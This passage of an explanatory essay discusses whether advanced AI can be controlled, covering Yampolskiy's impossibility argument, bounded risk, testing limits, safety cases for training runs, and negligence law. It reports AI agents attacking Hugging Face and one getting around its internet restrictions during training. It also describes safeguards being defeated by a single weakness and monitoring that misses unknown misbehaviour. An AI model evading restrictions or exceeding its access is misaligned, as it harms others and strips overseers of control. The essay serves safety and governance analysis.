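A limit of this kind would reduce the gap in ability between the forecaster and the agent, which causes most of the difficulties in predicting advanced AI. Regulators would need a way to measure that gap. If AI systems are strange intelligences, far better than people at some things and worse at others, no single number can measure the gap, and a limit on average ability could allow a system that is dangerously good at one thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called such a limit a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

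### Is anything less than complete safety enough?

Yampolskiy concludes that people can't solve the control problem and that the best they can hope for is "Safer AI", which will never be 100% safe. He says this isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake, because then "there is no such thing as partial safety".

The usual reply is that nothing else is 100% safe either. Nobody can prove that a bridge will never collapse, but engineers can make a collapse so unlikely that people are willing to drive across it. They work with bounded risk, which means they give good reasons to think that the probability of a failure is below some figure.

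People either die out or don't, but the probability of extinction can be anything from 0 to 1, so it is also misleading to say that there is no partial safety from it. If the risk is 1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving for a century. If safety measures reduce the risk to 0.01% a year, the chance is 99%. Yampolskiy could answer that even the smaller risk adds up, since humanity would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving for 100,000 years. But that assumes the risk never falls. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future years is less than 2%.

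In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build their systems and how societies govern them. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a good objection to treating impossibility results as settling the question of control, but it doesn't show that the risk is small or that developers will make the choices that reduce it.

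This reply doesn't address Yampolskiy's point about the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally try to find out whether a problem is solvable before they put effort into solving it, and he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that people can control a superintelligence. We can't infer whether the remaining risk is one in a billion or one in two from a proof that complete safety is impossible, or from the lack of a proof that control is possible. Builders who want to rely on the risk being bounded have to establish a bound.

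#### Rare, novel and irreversible failures

Bridge engineers get their figures from tests, knowledge of materials and many earlier bridges. Each of these helps less with advanced AI.

Tests can't easily reveal rare failures. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Jones and colleagues' method of extrapolating from a small test requires fewer tests, but it only works for failures someone has already thought of.

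Past experience may give a wrong estimate of the risk if the failure is of a new kind. Suppose a developer uses four safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. But if there is also a 1% chance that the system finds a single weakness that defeats all four, the total risk is about 1%, a hundred times higher. Ordinary tests of each safeguard wouldn't reveal this added risk, because the weakness matters only when an agent is capable enough to find it.

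Irreversible failures are the biggest problem for the reply. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and designers changed the next aircraft. Early risk estimates could be badly wrong without preventing later flights. If a failure of advanced AI left no survivors, nobody could learn from it, so the first risk estimate has to be good enough.

The reply therefore works for failures that are common enough to measure and small enough to recover from, which probably includes most of what goes wrong with AI today. For other failures, it shows that a bound would be valuable but not that anyone has one. People can partly avoid this problem by limiting what a system can affect, which can make an otherwise irreversible failure recoverable. For example, an AI that recommends when to open a dam's gates can be wrong once without flooding a town if an engineer checks the river before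 acting. If people can't find a bound in this or a similar way, they can wait. Yampolskiy's argument is a good reason to wait, even though it doesn't show how large the risk is.

### Safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a *safety case* as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A safety case doesn't have to show that a system is perfectly safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, similarly write of a system that is "acceptably safe".

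People usually write a safety case before they put a system into use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents earlier, before they continue any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on their most advanced models. This makes sense because AI agents can do harm before release, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. A week before the proposal, another OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training.

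The proposal combines several of the approaches above. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜, the documents should explain how training will discourage bad behaviour and how the developer will isolate and monitor the model. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report. Any senior reviewer can veto the run, and the company must be ready to pause training if a new problem undermines the case.

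This requires people to state why they expect the result to be acceptable, in enough detail for somebody else to find a mistake. They can do so without predicting what the model will do. Such an argument is better than an unexplained assurance like the aircraft engineer's, and the pause leaves room for new evidence to overturn it.

The proposal has gaps, as the limits on prediction would lead us to expect. Its monitoring only needs to catch known types of misbehaviour, so the safety case must rely on something else for unknown types. A flaw in the argument can also add far more risk than the argument estimates. Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the real risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure. Reviewers would reduce the overall risk much more by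 checking the reasoning than by adding another safeguard to the calculation.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the full version would be far better than current practice, but didn't know whether it would be enough. The dissenting report's writer and the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, so a lot depends on whether outside auditors can check the case.

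### When is harm foreseeable in law?

If an AI system causes harm, a court may have to decide whether its developer should have foreseen the harm. Under negligence law in Britain and many other countries, people are generally liable only for the kinds of harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. This might seem to excuse the developer of any system too capable to predict.

But courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy went to explore it, a lamp fell in, and an explosion burned him badly. The judges held that the foreseeable risk of a lamp burning a child was enough for liability, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

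The answer depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner*, which the Court of Appeal in London decided soon afterwards, a cover fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid at a factory. People could have foreseen a splash, but instead the heat changed the cover chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the employer wasn't liable.

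Courts in AI cases will face the same choice. "The agent will harm someone" is so vague that a developer could always have foreseen it, while "the agent will use this flaw in this company's software on a Tuesday" is so detailed that no developer could have. A description like "the agent will break into another organisation's computers to do better on a task" falls between the two, and a developer may well be able to foresee that without knowing how the agent would do it. If courts required developers to foresee the method, the companies with the most capable and least predictable systems would have the best defence, which would reward them for not understanding what they build.

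To prove negligence, an injured person has to show both that the harm was foreseeable and that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A lack of reasonable care may be hard to show if the only effective precaution was closing a loophole that nobody knew about. It is easier to show if the developer could have prevented the harm without knowing about the loophole, for example by keeping the agent off the internet.

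Bostrom and Yudkowsky also raise the problem of whom to hold responsible. They suspect that officials who fear blame for a bad decision would rather follow an AI's recommendation than override it, because they can then blame the AI. Such an official has little reason to check whether the recommendation is good, even if the system has an override button so that someone will check.
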